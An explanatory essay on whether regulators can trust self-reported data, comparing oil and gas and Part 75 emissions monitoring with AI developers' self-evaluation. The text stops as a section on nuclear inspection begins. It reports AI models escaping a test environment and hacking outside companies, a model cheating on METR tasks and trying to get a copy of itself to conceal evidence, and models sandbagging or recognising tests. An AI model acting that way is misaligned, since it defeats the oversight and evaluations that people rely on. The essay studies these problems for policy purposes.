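# Can regulators trust data that a firm collects with its own equipment?

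## Why regulators rely on firms' own measurements

Under self-monitoring, a regulated firm measures its own compliance and reports the result. Governments also use self-monitoring outside industry. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) cites police officers, who switch on the body cameras that record their own conduct, and countries, which count the greenhouse gases they have promised to cut. Environmental law relies on self-monitoring more than most fields do, and the states and companies it regulates often keep the data that show whether they obey the rules.

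Regulators rely on firms' own measurements mostly for practical reasons. A firm can reach its equipment at any hour, employs the people who understand it, and has the money to install instruments. The regulator has limited staff and many sites to cover. The firm is also usually the first to see that something has gone wrong.

### Oil and gas reporting in the United States

American oil and gas operators report almost everything that regulators know about them, including emissions, spill sizes, pressure test results and the volume of gas a well produces. Regulators read the reports and send inspectors to check some of them. Webb (2026), in *Regulators rely on fossil fuel industry data. How often is it wrong?*, describes a poll that asked 21 state and five federal agencies how well this works. Twelve state and three federal agencies replied.

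Regulators rely on firms' own measurements in large part because they have few inspectors. Texas, the largest producer, has 131 field inspectors. New Mexico, which is second in oil, has 18, while Michigan has 30, even though New Mexico pumped 238 times as much crude in September 2025. Louisiana sorts its wells by risk and visits the riskiest every year, most others every three years, and the safest about every five years. Between visits to the safest wells, the state depends almost entirely on the data operators send.

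Some of the data that operators sent was false. The largest case that Webb describes began in the summer of 2024, when Chevron and Civitas Resources told Colorado's regulator that they suspected their own subcontractors of falsifying data. State investigators have since found more than 3,200 faked data points in reports that two environmental consultancies produced between 2021 and 2024. The faked data affected 404 sites in one county. Many of the figures supported requests to declare a site clean, and the state closed several sites based on them. In Texas, regulators have referred 81 instances of false data for legal enforcement since 2020. Offshore, federal investigators found in 2023 that a servicing company had bypassed safety valves and falsified required safety tests. Two people died of hydrogen sulfide poisoning at an Aghorn Energy site in Texas in 2019, and company officials later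 admitted falsifying well-integrity tests and pressure charts.

Nobody knows how often firms falsify the data they file. Dwayne Purvis, an energy consultant, told Webb that most operators are accurate and reliable in most of what they file, and the regulators agree with him that typing errors far outnumber lies. Adam Peltz of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, thinks that an "unknown but huge number" of errors gets through, because no state has the staff to audit the data systematically. These views are compatible, but the figures can't show whether fraud is rare or just rarely detected. Utah and Virginia say they have never found a falsified report, but they may have missed some. Oklahoma and Louisiana keep no count. Colorado learned of its largest case because the companies reported it.

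Self-reporting is still useful. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Webb that it remains a cornerstone of enforcement because it "brings problems to light quickly", and the Colorado disclosure is an example. But relying on it raises the question of where errors can enter the data between the well and the regulator.

### The path of one reading

Aghorn falsified records of pressure tests on wells. In this kind of test, the operator seals off a space inside the well, raises the pressure, and checks whether it holds. A fall in pressure suggests a leak.

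The path starts with a physical quantity, here the true pressure in the sealed space from minute to minute. By this point the operator has already chosen which well to test, on what day, and for how long. Anything outside those choices produces no reading, so the operator can omit information without falsifying a number.

A sensor then turns the pressure into a signal, and two sorts of error come in with it. Bias is error that pushes readings in one direction and does not average out. Noise is error that varies from reading to reading and shrinks when readings are averaged. If the true pressure is P, the i-th reading is

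P + b + eᵢ

where b is the bias, the same every time, and eᵢ is the noise, which differs each time and is zero on average. With n independent readings, the typical size of the noise left in their average falls in proportion to 1/√n, while b stays exactly as it was. Suppose a gauge reads 15 psi (pounds per square inch) too high and its readings also scatter by about 15 psi. The average of 100 readings will scatter by only 1.5 psi. It will still be 15 psi too high, and it will look very precise.

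Next, software converts the signal into a number. It applies a conversion factor, averages over some interval, and perhaps discards spikes that look like glitches. A wrong factor biases every later figure. A glitch filter can remove a spike that mattered, which is again omission, though somebody may have written the filtering rule years earlier for good reasons.

Once a real measurement is stored in a chart, file or laboratory report, someone can alter the record so that it no longer matches the measurement. One of the two Colorado consultancies told regulators that an employee had altered laboratory reports without the knowledge of the oil company that had hired the consultancy.

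The firm prepares its report from the record. At this stage, clerks mistype figures and leave fields blank, which regulators say are the errors they see most often. Some reports also include made-up numbers for measurements that no one took. Webb reports that the Interior Department has fined and investigated companies for faking tests of blowout preventers, the valves that seal an offshore well in an emergency, because employees feared that the equipment would fail a real test.

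A regulator can reach the wrong conclusion even when every number in a report is true. EPA rules typically let an air-quality monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. Mu and colleagues point out that federal regulators ignore the missing days, which amounts to assuming that the air on those days was like the air on the others. If the gaps fall on the dirtiest days, the regulator underestimates the pollution.

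### Why honest error and manipulation look alike

Omissions, bias and wrong figures in a form can be accidental or deliberate, and the record looks the same either way. Regulators can't tell from a blank field whether the clerk forgot it or was told to leave it blank. In Colorado, when a form looks odd, staff ask the operator whether there was a clerical error. That is a sensible first step, but it relies on an answer from the operator under suspicion.

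An air monitor on the roof of the Jersey City firehouse in New Jersey shows how hard the distinction can be. On 9 September 2013, officials closed two of three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge, in what later proved to be an act of political revenge, and traffic backed up for five days. The monitor recorded none of it. It had stopped on 6 September and stayed off for 13 days, its longest gap in the decade since its installation. The EPA investigated and put the gap down to equipment malfunction. Others suspected that someone had switched the monitor off to keep the pollution out of the record. (The party monitoring itself here was a state government and not a company, but the incentive is the same: a county that breaches the federal standard faces expensive obligations.)

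A single gap in the readings can't show whether a monitor was shut off deliberately, so Mu and colleagues examined seven years of gaps. Between 2007 and 2014, the city issued 21 pollution alerts based on forecasts of bad air. The monitor normally delivered 88% of its scheduled daily readings, but on alert days that figure fell by 28 percentage points. Random breakdowns would be unrelated to the forecast, so the pattern is evidence against simple malfunction, though it doesn't prove intent. EPA officials who saw the findings suggested that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode so that they would be ready for it. Mu and colleagues conclude only that the pattern is consistent with strategic shutdowns, and they leave open what happened during the traffic jam.

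The direction of the errors is a further clue to whether a firm has manipulated its data. Manipulation tends to favour the firm, whereas honest mistakes should fall in both directions and sometimes make it look worse than it is. But honest errors can also lean in the firm's favour, because an operator will probably check the gauge and repeat the test after an alarming result but simply file a reassuring one. The errors that remain are then mostly ones that make the firm look better, even though nobody has lied.

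Competent fraud is the hardest case for a regulator because it looks like good data. A falsifier who knows how a normal pressure chart looks will draw a fake that matches it.

"The firm" can also be more than one party. Chevron says that its contractor hid the falsified data from both Chevron and the state. Chevron has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, it passed false figures to its regulator for years without knowing it.

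### What AI developers measure

An AI developer here means a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Developers use their own systems to measure three things that regulators care about.

The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers calculate it from records of their own chips or from the model's design. Laws use it as a rough sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be.

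Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some check for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or biological knowledge, and others for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for.

Developers also log what their models do inside the company, where AI systems now write code and run experiments with access the public never gets.

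An evaluation score is produced in the same steps as the well pressure reading. The quantity being measured is what the model can do. The sensor is the set of tasks together with the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory, sets its limits and scores its answers. The stored record is the transcript of each run, and the report is the system card that the developer publishes with a new model. Evaluations also have the same kinds of error, including missing scores for skills that nobody tested. A harness with poor tools biases the score by making the model look weaker than it is in every run. Chance in the model's answers adds noise, so the score varies from run to run.

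Evaluators told NPR they worry that AI models, unlike the gas measured by a pressure gauge, may recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe no one is watching. Researchers disagree about how much evaluations are worth under these conditions. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says they become less accurate as the systems grow more complex. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce still counts their results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

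The case for self-monitoring is at least as strong in AI as in an oil field. The developer holds the model, the chips and the logs, and most of the experts work for developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checking, estimates that there are a few dozen outside evaluation organisations worldwide. Developers have known for some time that relying on their own measurements has weaknesses. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development", an early report by OpenAI and others on how outsiders might verify companies' claims about AI, recommended third-party auditing, audit trails for safety-critical systems, and a trial in which a developer would measure in great detail the computing power used by a single project.

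In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows of these events only because the companies chose to disclose them. They advocate a bill that would require outside checks, and their account is slightly oversimplified, since Hugging Face's own security team had also noticed the intrusion. But their argument holds for the Anthropic cases, because the evidence was in the company's records and nobody had checked them for break-ins until the company had a reason to look.

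### What the law asks developers to report, and who checks

California was the first American state to pass such a law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and comply with a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The law forbids materially false statements about these matters and backs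 this with civil penalties, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The developer measures almost every quantity in that list, against thresholds it sets itself. Incident reports also depend on the developer's own records, because the 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident starts only when the developer discovers it. The Anthropic intrusions may or may not have met the law's definition of such an incident, but they show that discovery can come months after the event.

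Even determining which companies SB 53 covers depends on self-monitoring. Outsiders can look up a company's revenue if it publishes its accounts, but they have no similar document for training compute, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to report that figure to anyone. The legislature evidently saw this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

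SB 53 does not require an audit. Two other Californian laws, both dated 9 September 2026, regulate auditors, but neither requires an audit either. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are expert auditors of AI risk, but it states that no developer has to hire one. The second, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law from 1 January 2029. It also requires auditors to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available to them.

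New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and the European Union's AI Act generally make developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them in documents they write themselves, according to a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Neither law requires an outside evaluation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that New York requires no annual audit, and NPR describes the EU Act as recommending outside evaluators to large developers without requiring them. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, and an accuracy rule for estimates of training compute.

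The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No other state requires this. Developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, and report critical safety incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first compulsory audits of AI developers in any American state will therefore come in 2028 at the earliest, and California's register of auditors may not open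 until 2029.

An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its published framework without rerunning any evaluations. That may be why NPR could still report, months after the Illinois law was signed, that no law mandates third-party evaluations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, separates the two tasks more clearly. It would require large developers to retain an independent auditor each year to check compliance with their own frameworks. Very large developers (over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending across three years) would also need a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, which is a harder question than whether the developer kept to them. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that impose new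 duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so if it passes, it could displace the Illinois audit before the first one takes place. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to NPR, the companies agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Anthropic has separately announced embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems.

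### What has to hold before a regulator can use the data

In October 2026, then, regulators of AI mostly receive what developers choose to measure, and compulsory outside checks are still to come. Whether such data can support a decision depends on conditions that other industries have had decades to work out:

- Someone has to calibrate the instrument, which means comparing its readings with a reference of known value and then correcting or rejecting it.
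- The regulator has to know how large the noise is, since a wide margin of error can hide a real breach.
- The count of training compute has to rest on a method that another party can repeat and check.
- The measurements need enough coverage, which is the share of the regulated activity, and of the time it runs, that they capture.
- Custody, or control over a record from the moment it is made until the regulator uses it, has to be tight enough that nobody can change the record unnoticed.
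- The people who check the data must not depend on the firm's goodwill for their pay or their access.
- Some evidence has to come from outside the firm's control, and a false report has to cost the firm more than it gains.

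## Calibration against a known reference

American power stations measure their own pollution, and the readings determine how much they pay for it. Under the Acid Rain Program, which dates from 1990, a plant needs one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide (SO₂) it emits in a year. The EPA caps the number of allowances, and plants can buy and sell them. EPA's *Overview* (2015), the first chapter of a guide for plant operators, explains why accurate monitors matter to both the plant and the regulator. The plant wastes allowances if its monitor reads high, and can emit more than it has paid for if the monitor reads low.

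The monitoring rules are in Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations. According to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), other emissions trading programmes have adopted the same rules, and most plants comply by installing a continuous emission monitoring system. A typical system has a probe in the stack (the chimney), analysers that measure the concentration of each gas, a flow monitor that measures how fast the gas is moving, and software that converts the signals into tons of emissions.

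The plant is responsible for all of this equipment. Part 75 gives it a wide choice of designs but requires the system to pass tests against references that the plant didn't make. These references are cylinders of gas with a certified concentration and a second set of measurements that a testing team takes at the stack.

### Gas of known concentration

Once a day, the operator feeds the monitor two gases, one at or near zero and one higher up its range, and compares the readings with the labels on the cylinders. The error is

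calibration error = |R − A| / S × 100%

where R is the concentration of the gas, A is the monitor's reading, and S is the span, a value slightly above the highest concentration the plant is likely to emit. If the span is 500 parts per million (ppm) and a 450 ppm gas gives a reading of 441 ppm, the error is 9/500, or 1.8%. J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), a commercial reprint of the rule, gives a limit of 2.5% of span for the seven-day version of this test, which most new SO₂ monitors must pass before the EPA certifies them. A separate appendix sets the limit for daily operation.

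Two details of the procedure make it harder to cheat. The operator has to record the reading before adjusting the monitor, so a reset can't hide how far the instrument had drifted. In systems that draw gas out of the stack, the test gas has to pass through the same filters and sample lines as the flue gas, and through as much of the probe as is practical, so the check reveals leaks and blockages in the tubing as well as faults in the analyser.

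A monitor can be right near both ends of its scale and wrong in the middle. The linearity check looks for this with three gases, at 20–30%, 50–60% and 80–100% of span. The operator injects each gas three times, never the same one twice in a row, and averages the readings. This time the formula divides by the concentration of the gas:

error in linearity = |R − A| / R × 100%

The error can be at most 5% of the reference gas's concentration at each of the three levels, though a monitor also passes if it is within 5 ppm. Dividing the error by this concentration instead of the span makes the check stricter at the low end. For a monitor with a span of 500 ppm, an error of 7 ppm is 1.4% of the span but 5.6% of a 125 ppm gas, so the monitor fails.

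The cylinders of reference gas also need checking. The best reference gases come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement institute. Many plants can use a commercial product called EPA Protocol gas, whose producer must certify that the concentration on the label is accurate to within 2%, at 95% confidence. The EPA runs a programme to verify these gases. *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing* (2011) revised that programme. The reference gas therefore has a known margin of error, which someone other than the plant has certified.

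The plant can carry out both gas checks itself, following written procedures that the rules require it to keep.

### The relative accuracy test

A monitor can pass every gas check and still mismeasure what leaves the stack. For example, flue gas doesn't always mix evenly, and a probe placed where the pollutant is less concentrated will give low readings however well the analyser works. The relative accuracy test audit therefore compares the monitor's readings with measurements of the stack gas taken at the same time by a separate reference method.

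Since March 2012, only an "air emission testing body" has been allowed to carry out this test, with at least one qualified person supervising on site. The plant obtains proof of the tester's competence, either a certificate from an accreditation body or a letter signed by the tester's own senior management. These testers follow a standard from the standards organisation ASTM, which defines a testing body as "a company or other entity" that tests emissions. That definition alone doesn't require the tester to be independent of the plant.

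The testers can bubble stack gas through a solution that absorbs the SO₂ and send the solution to a laboratory, a method called wet chemistry, or they can bring their own analysers, often in a van. They take at least nine pairs of measurements, each pair covering the same period, while the plant burns its normal fuel at a normal load. Each run for a gas monitor lasts at least 21 minutes. Testers may do extra runs and reject up to three, as long as nine remain, but they must also report the rejected runs.

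For each run, the difference is

d = reference − monitor

A positive d means that the monitor read low. The testers then calculate the mean of the differences and a confidence coefficient, cc, which allows for the scatter between runs:

cc = t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs, and t is a value from a statistical table, 2.306 for nine runs. Relative accuracy adds the two together and compares them with the average reference measurement:

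relative accuracy = (|mean d| + |cc|) / mean reference × 100%

Despite the name, a lower "relative accuracy" figure is better, and the limit is 10%. At low-emitting plants, where the reference readings average 250 ppm of SO₂ or less, the monitor also passes if its mean is within 15 ppm of the reference mean.

Suppose nine runs give a mean difference of 8 ppm between the monitor and the reference method, with a standard deviation of 6 ppm, and the reference readings average 200 ppm. The confidence coefficient is then 2.306 × 6 / 3, or 4.6 ppm. Relative accuracy is (8 + 4.6) / 200, or 6.3%, so the monitor passes.

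### Correcting a monitor that reads low

The monitor in this example passed, but it reads 8 ppm low on average. The relative accuracy formula combines bias and noise, so the regulator can't tell from the result how much of each there is. EPA recognized the risk that a monitor that always read 9% low could pass a 10% accuracy test, and the plant would under-report its emissions by 9% all year.

Part 75 therefore puts the same nine pairs through a bias test. If mean d is larger than cc, the monitor counts as biased low, because noise alone would produce such a low result at most 2.5% of the time. In the example, 8 is larger than 4.6, so the monitor fails the bias test. The plant can find and fix the cause, which the EPA prefers. Otherwise it must multiply its later readings by a bias adjustment factor:

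1 + |mean d| / mean monitor reading = 1 + 8/192 = 1.042

The monitor's average was 192 ppm, and multiplying it by 1.042 raises it to the reference average of 200 ppm. The factor applies until the next accuracy test, typically six months or a year later. If the uncorrected readings for a year total 9,600 tons of SO₂, the plant must surrender 10,000 allowances. According to the guide, uncorrected bias usually leads to adjustments of 3% to 4%, so this plant's 4.2% would be slightly higher than normal.

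The rules have no matching correction for a monitor that reads high. They allow high readings within the 10% limit because these readings make the plant lose allowances, which gives it a reason to repair the monitor. The EPA therefore only needs to correct errors that benefit the plant.

The test has a weakness, which the arithmetic brings out. Keep the mean difference at 8 ppm but double the standard deviation to 12 ppm, and cc rises to 9.2 ppm. Relative accuracy is now 8.6%, still a pass, but the bias test finds nothing because 8 is smaller than 9.2. The noisier monitor reads just as low as the other one and escapes the correction. The accuracy limit keeps this loophole fairly small. To escape, mean d must be no larger than cc, and the two together can't exceed 10% of the reference average, so mean d can't exceed 5% of it. (Low-emitting plants that use the 15 ppm alternative have somewhat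 more room.)

These rules have changed little in outline since the 1990s, although some details are different. EPA's guide to eliminating bias dates from 1994, according to the agency's *Part 75 CEMS Field Audit Manual* (2003). The guide gives a 15% accuracy limit for flow monitors and the current rule sets 10%, but both use the same formulas for relative accuracy. The July 2026 version of the eCFR (2026), the government's online edition of the regulations, still has a section on adjustment for bias.

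The EPA acknowledges that the true concentration of SO₂ in a stack is rarely known, and that it treats the result of the reference method as true. Calibration under Part 75 relies on an agreed procedure, supported by gases prepared to a known concentration.

### Human performance as a reference for AI

No supplier can provide an AI model whose ability to help build a weapon is certified to within 2%. An evaluator who wants to check a test of that ability has to use another reference, and the most developed substitute is human performance.

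METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its scale. It gives a model software tasks that it has rated by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, counts actions instead. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation tested about 500 members of the public before launch, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

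Human results make the scores easier to interpret than a percentage alone. But they are much less stable than a cylinder of reference gas, because they depend on who took part and how the evaluator summarised their results. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of its environments. OpenAI used the logs of the human games to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public ones. Both figures can be right, because the first measures what people can solve and the second measures how efficiently the average person plays. A developer could therefore truthfully describe a model that scores 60% as above or below human level, depending on which figure it used for comparison.

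Test conditions also matter. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in a setup where it could write and run its own code. The model built maze solvers and search programs for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, and doesn't compare them directly with the human testers' results.

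A scale based on human tasks also has an upper limit. Under Part 75, plants choose a measuring range so that most readings fall between 20% and 80% of full scale, where the instrument works best. AI evaluators can't easily do this, because the next model may be far more capable than the last and long tasks are expensive to build and time. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and the way it scored the test made the problem worse.

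### How the scoring rule changes the result

METR detected cheating on its tasks more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, the model exposed information about the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

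METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the range that METR considers reliable. Discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

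All three calculations used the same model and tasks, but changing the rule for cheating changed the result by a factor of more than 20. By comparison, the monitor in the worked example needed a correction of about 4%.

There are reasonable arguments for each rule. A company that wants to know how much the model can do without cheating should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about hacking might not, because a model that can break into the test environment has shown a skill that matters, and a score of zero hides it. Discarding the attempts can bias the results, even though it looks neutral, because it removes the tasks where the model was most likely to cheat, and these may not be typical. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat.

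METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but after its own instrument failed, METR relied partly on evidence from the company it was evaluating.

### How the harness changes the result

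On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same private set of ARC-AGI-3 games. The difference came mainly from the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

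The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published results for all six settings, which allow a comparison at each one:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
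| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The model scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's preferred harness with reasoning set to "none" than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism two months earlier. The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI concluded that evaluators should use the same settings as its products.

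ARC Prize kept both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The standard one compares models under the same conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the support its developer built for it. This is sensible as long as readers know which harness produced a score, and many didn't. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the lower figure came from the standard harness. TNW itself had published the comparison without that caveat. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

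OpenAI makes a good argument for its own settings, but in this case it wanted a high score. On a test for dangerous skills, a developer has reason to prefer a low score, and a harness that discards the model's earlier reasoning would produce one. The developer wouldn't have to falsify anything, because it could choose a plain, generic harness and defend the choice as fair to all models.

### Rerunning a fixed model

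Evaluators can detect this kind of change by storing an unaltered copy of one model as a reference and rerunning it whenever they change the harness, the tasks or the scoring. If its score moves by more than chance would explain, the test has changed. This resembles the daily gas check, and evaluators can do it without knowing the model's true ability.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the evaluators can't then correct the other scores the way a plant does with its bias adjustment factor. Switching harness multiplied Astra's score by 1.6 at maximum reasoning effort and by 5.6 at low effort. OpenAI's similar change multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.9, on a different set of games. A factor taken from one model would give badly wrong results for another, or even for the same model at another setting. Evaluators who change the harness would have to rerun every model they want to compare.

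A reference model is also of little use when it scores near either end of the scale. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so a change that made the test harder would hardly show in its score. Astra scores close to 100% in the Provider Adapter harness, so its score would barely rise if the test became easier. Evaluators would need several reference models spread across the range, for the same reason that the linearity check uses three gases. They would also need to replace these models as newer ones approached the top of the scale, and to make sure that developers kept the old versions available.

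### Planting something for evaluators to find

Fixed models help calibrate scores for ability, but evaluators also look for hidden faults, such as backdoors (secret triggers that make a model behave differently). Planted faults can serve as the known reference for this search. One team trains models to have particular faults, and a second team examines them without knowing what the faults are. The share of planted faults that the second team finds is its detection rate. Some of the models should have no planted fault, so that the exercise also measures false alarms.

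A detection rate tells a regulator how much a clean report is worth. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the evaluators find nothing. If they detect 90% of planted backdoors and never raise a false alarm, the chance that the model has one falls to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If they detect only half, it falls to 11%. Without a detection rate, the regulator can't tell these two reports apart.

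METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the detection rate matters. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents, and took it as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. The inference is reasonable, but nobody knows how many incidents the monitoring missed. METR says it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Planted faults would help because the people who planted them know how many there are.

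The main doubt is whether planted faults resemble real ones. A fault that researchers train into a model in a few days may be easier to find than one that develops over a long training run or one that the model's behavior conceals. The detection rate for planted faults would then overstate how often the same methods find real ones. Similarly, testing an emissions monitor with gas from a cylinder doesn't show whether its probe is in the wrong part of the stack.

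### Can capability scores be calibrated at all?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives reasons to think that the comparison with gas monitors fails. It examines the assumptions that evaluators make when they call an AI model safe. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

One assumption is that the test tasks are a good proxy for the dangerous task. Evaluators can't ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they set easier or partial tasks and infer from failure that the model couldn't carry out the attack. This only works if the attack requires the abilities being tested, because a model that found another route could fail the test and still be dangerous. Evaluators also assume that they have drawn out everything the model can do. If they used weak tools or poor prompts, or if the model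 deliberately underperformed, the score is too low.

Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions are weaker in some cases than in others. For misuse by people, evaluators can partly justify them by having more access to the model than a criminal would and by understanding the threat as well as a criminal does. For harm that an AI system might cause on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify either assumption. Part 75 has no equivalent problem, because although SO₂ can collect unevenly in a stack, its chemistry is predictable and doesn't change in response to being tested.

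The EPA doesn't know the true value of a plant's emissions either. It picked a reference method and required every plant to use it, so a ton of SO₂ now means the same thing in Ohio as in Texas. Evaluators could likewise agree on a harness, a set of tasks and a rule for handling cheating. Their scores would then be comparable, even if nobody could say what they measured in absolute terms. ARC Prize already does this with its standard harness.

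The reply is right about comparisons, which can be enough for some decisions. If a model has been in wide use for a year without causing serious harm, and a new model does no better under the same procedure, that is some evidence that the new one is no more dangerous. METR reasoned in a similar way when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. But a regulator often has to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed line, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A ranking can't establish this, because two models can get identical scores under an agreed procedure that underestimates both.

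An agreed procedure also works only while models behave as its designers expected. METR had a standard rule for handling cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and applying the rule gave a figure of 11.3 hours, which anyone could compare with the figures for earlier models. METR declined to rely on that figure because it depended so heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts, and want development to halt if the justification is inadequate. They consider evaluations useful for learning what a model can do, but object to using a low score as proof of safety. The examples from ARC-AGI-3 and METR support this objection. A model that scores high without cheating can do the task, but a low score may only show that the harness was poor.

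Part 75 deals with a similar imbalance by making doubtful readings count against the plant. It corrects low readings and leaves high ones alone. When nitrogen oxides exceed the monitor's range, the plant must report twice the full-scale value for that hour. A regulator of AI could do the same by using the highest score that a model achieves in any reasonable harness, and by treating a result beyond the test's reliable range as a failure to show that the model is below the threshold. Developers would complain that this exaggerates the danger, and sometimes it would, but that would give them a reason to build better tests, just as a plant has a reason to repair a monitor that reads high. The rule would not help with a model that deliberately underperforms in every harness.

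## Noise, and how much it can hide

Calibration reduces measurement error but doesn't eliminate it, and a dishonest firm can hide a false report within the error that remains. Suppose a plant reports 100 tons of emissions and an inspector's own instruments give 103. The 3-ton gap is good grounds for suspicion if the two sets of instruments normally agree to within half a ton, but it is weak evidence of a false report if they often differ by 5 tons. If nobody has measured how much they normally differ, the plant can blame almost any gap on error, and the inspector can't disprove it.

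A regulator can therefore detect a false report only when the falsehood is larger than the known error of the measurements. Nuclear inspectors calculate this threshold because they must decide whether a few missing kilograms of plutonium are due to measurement error or theft.

### How nuclear inspectors check declared values

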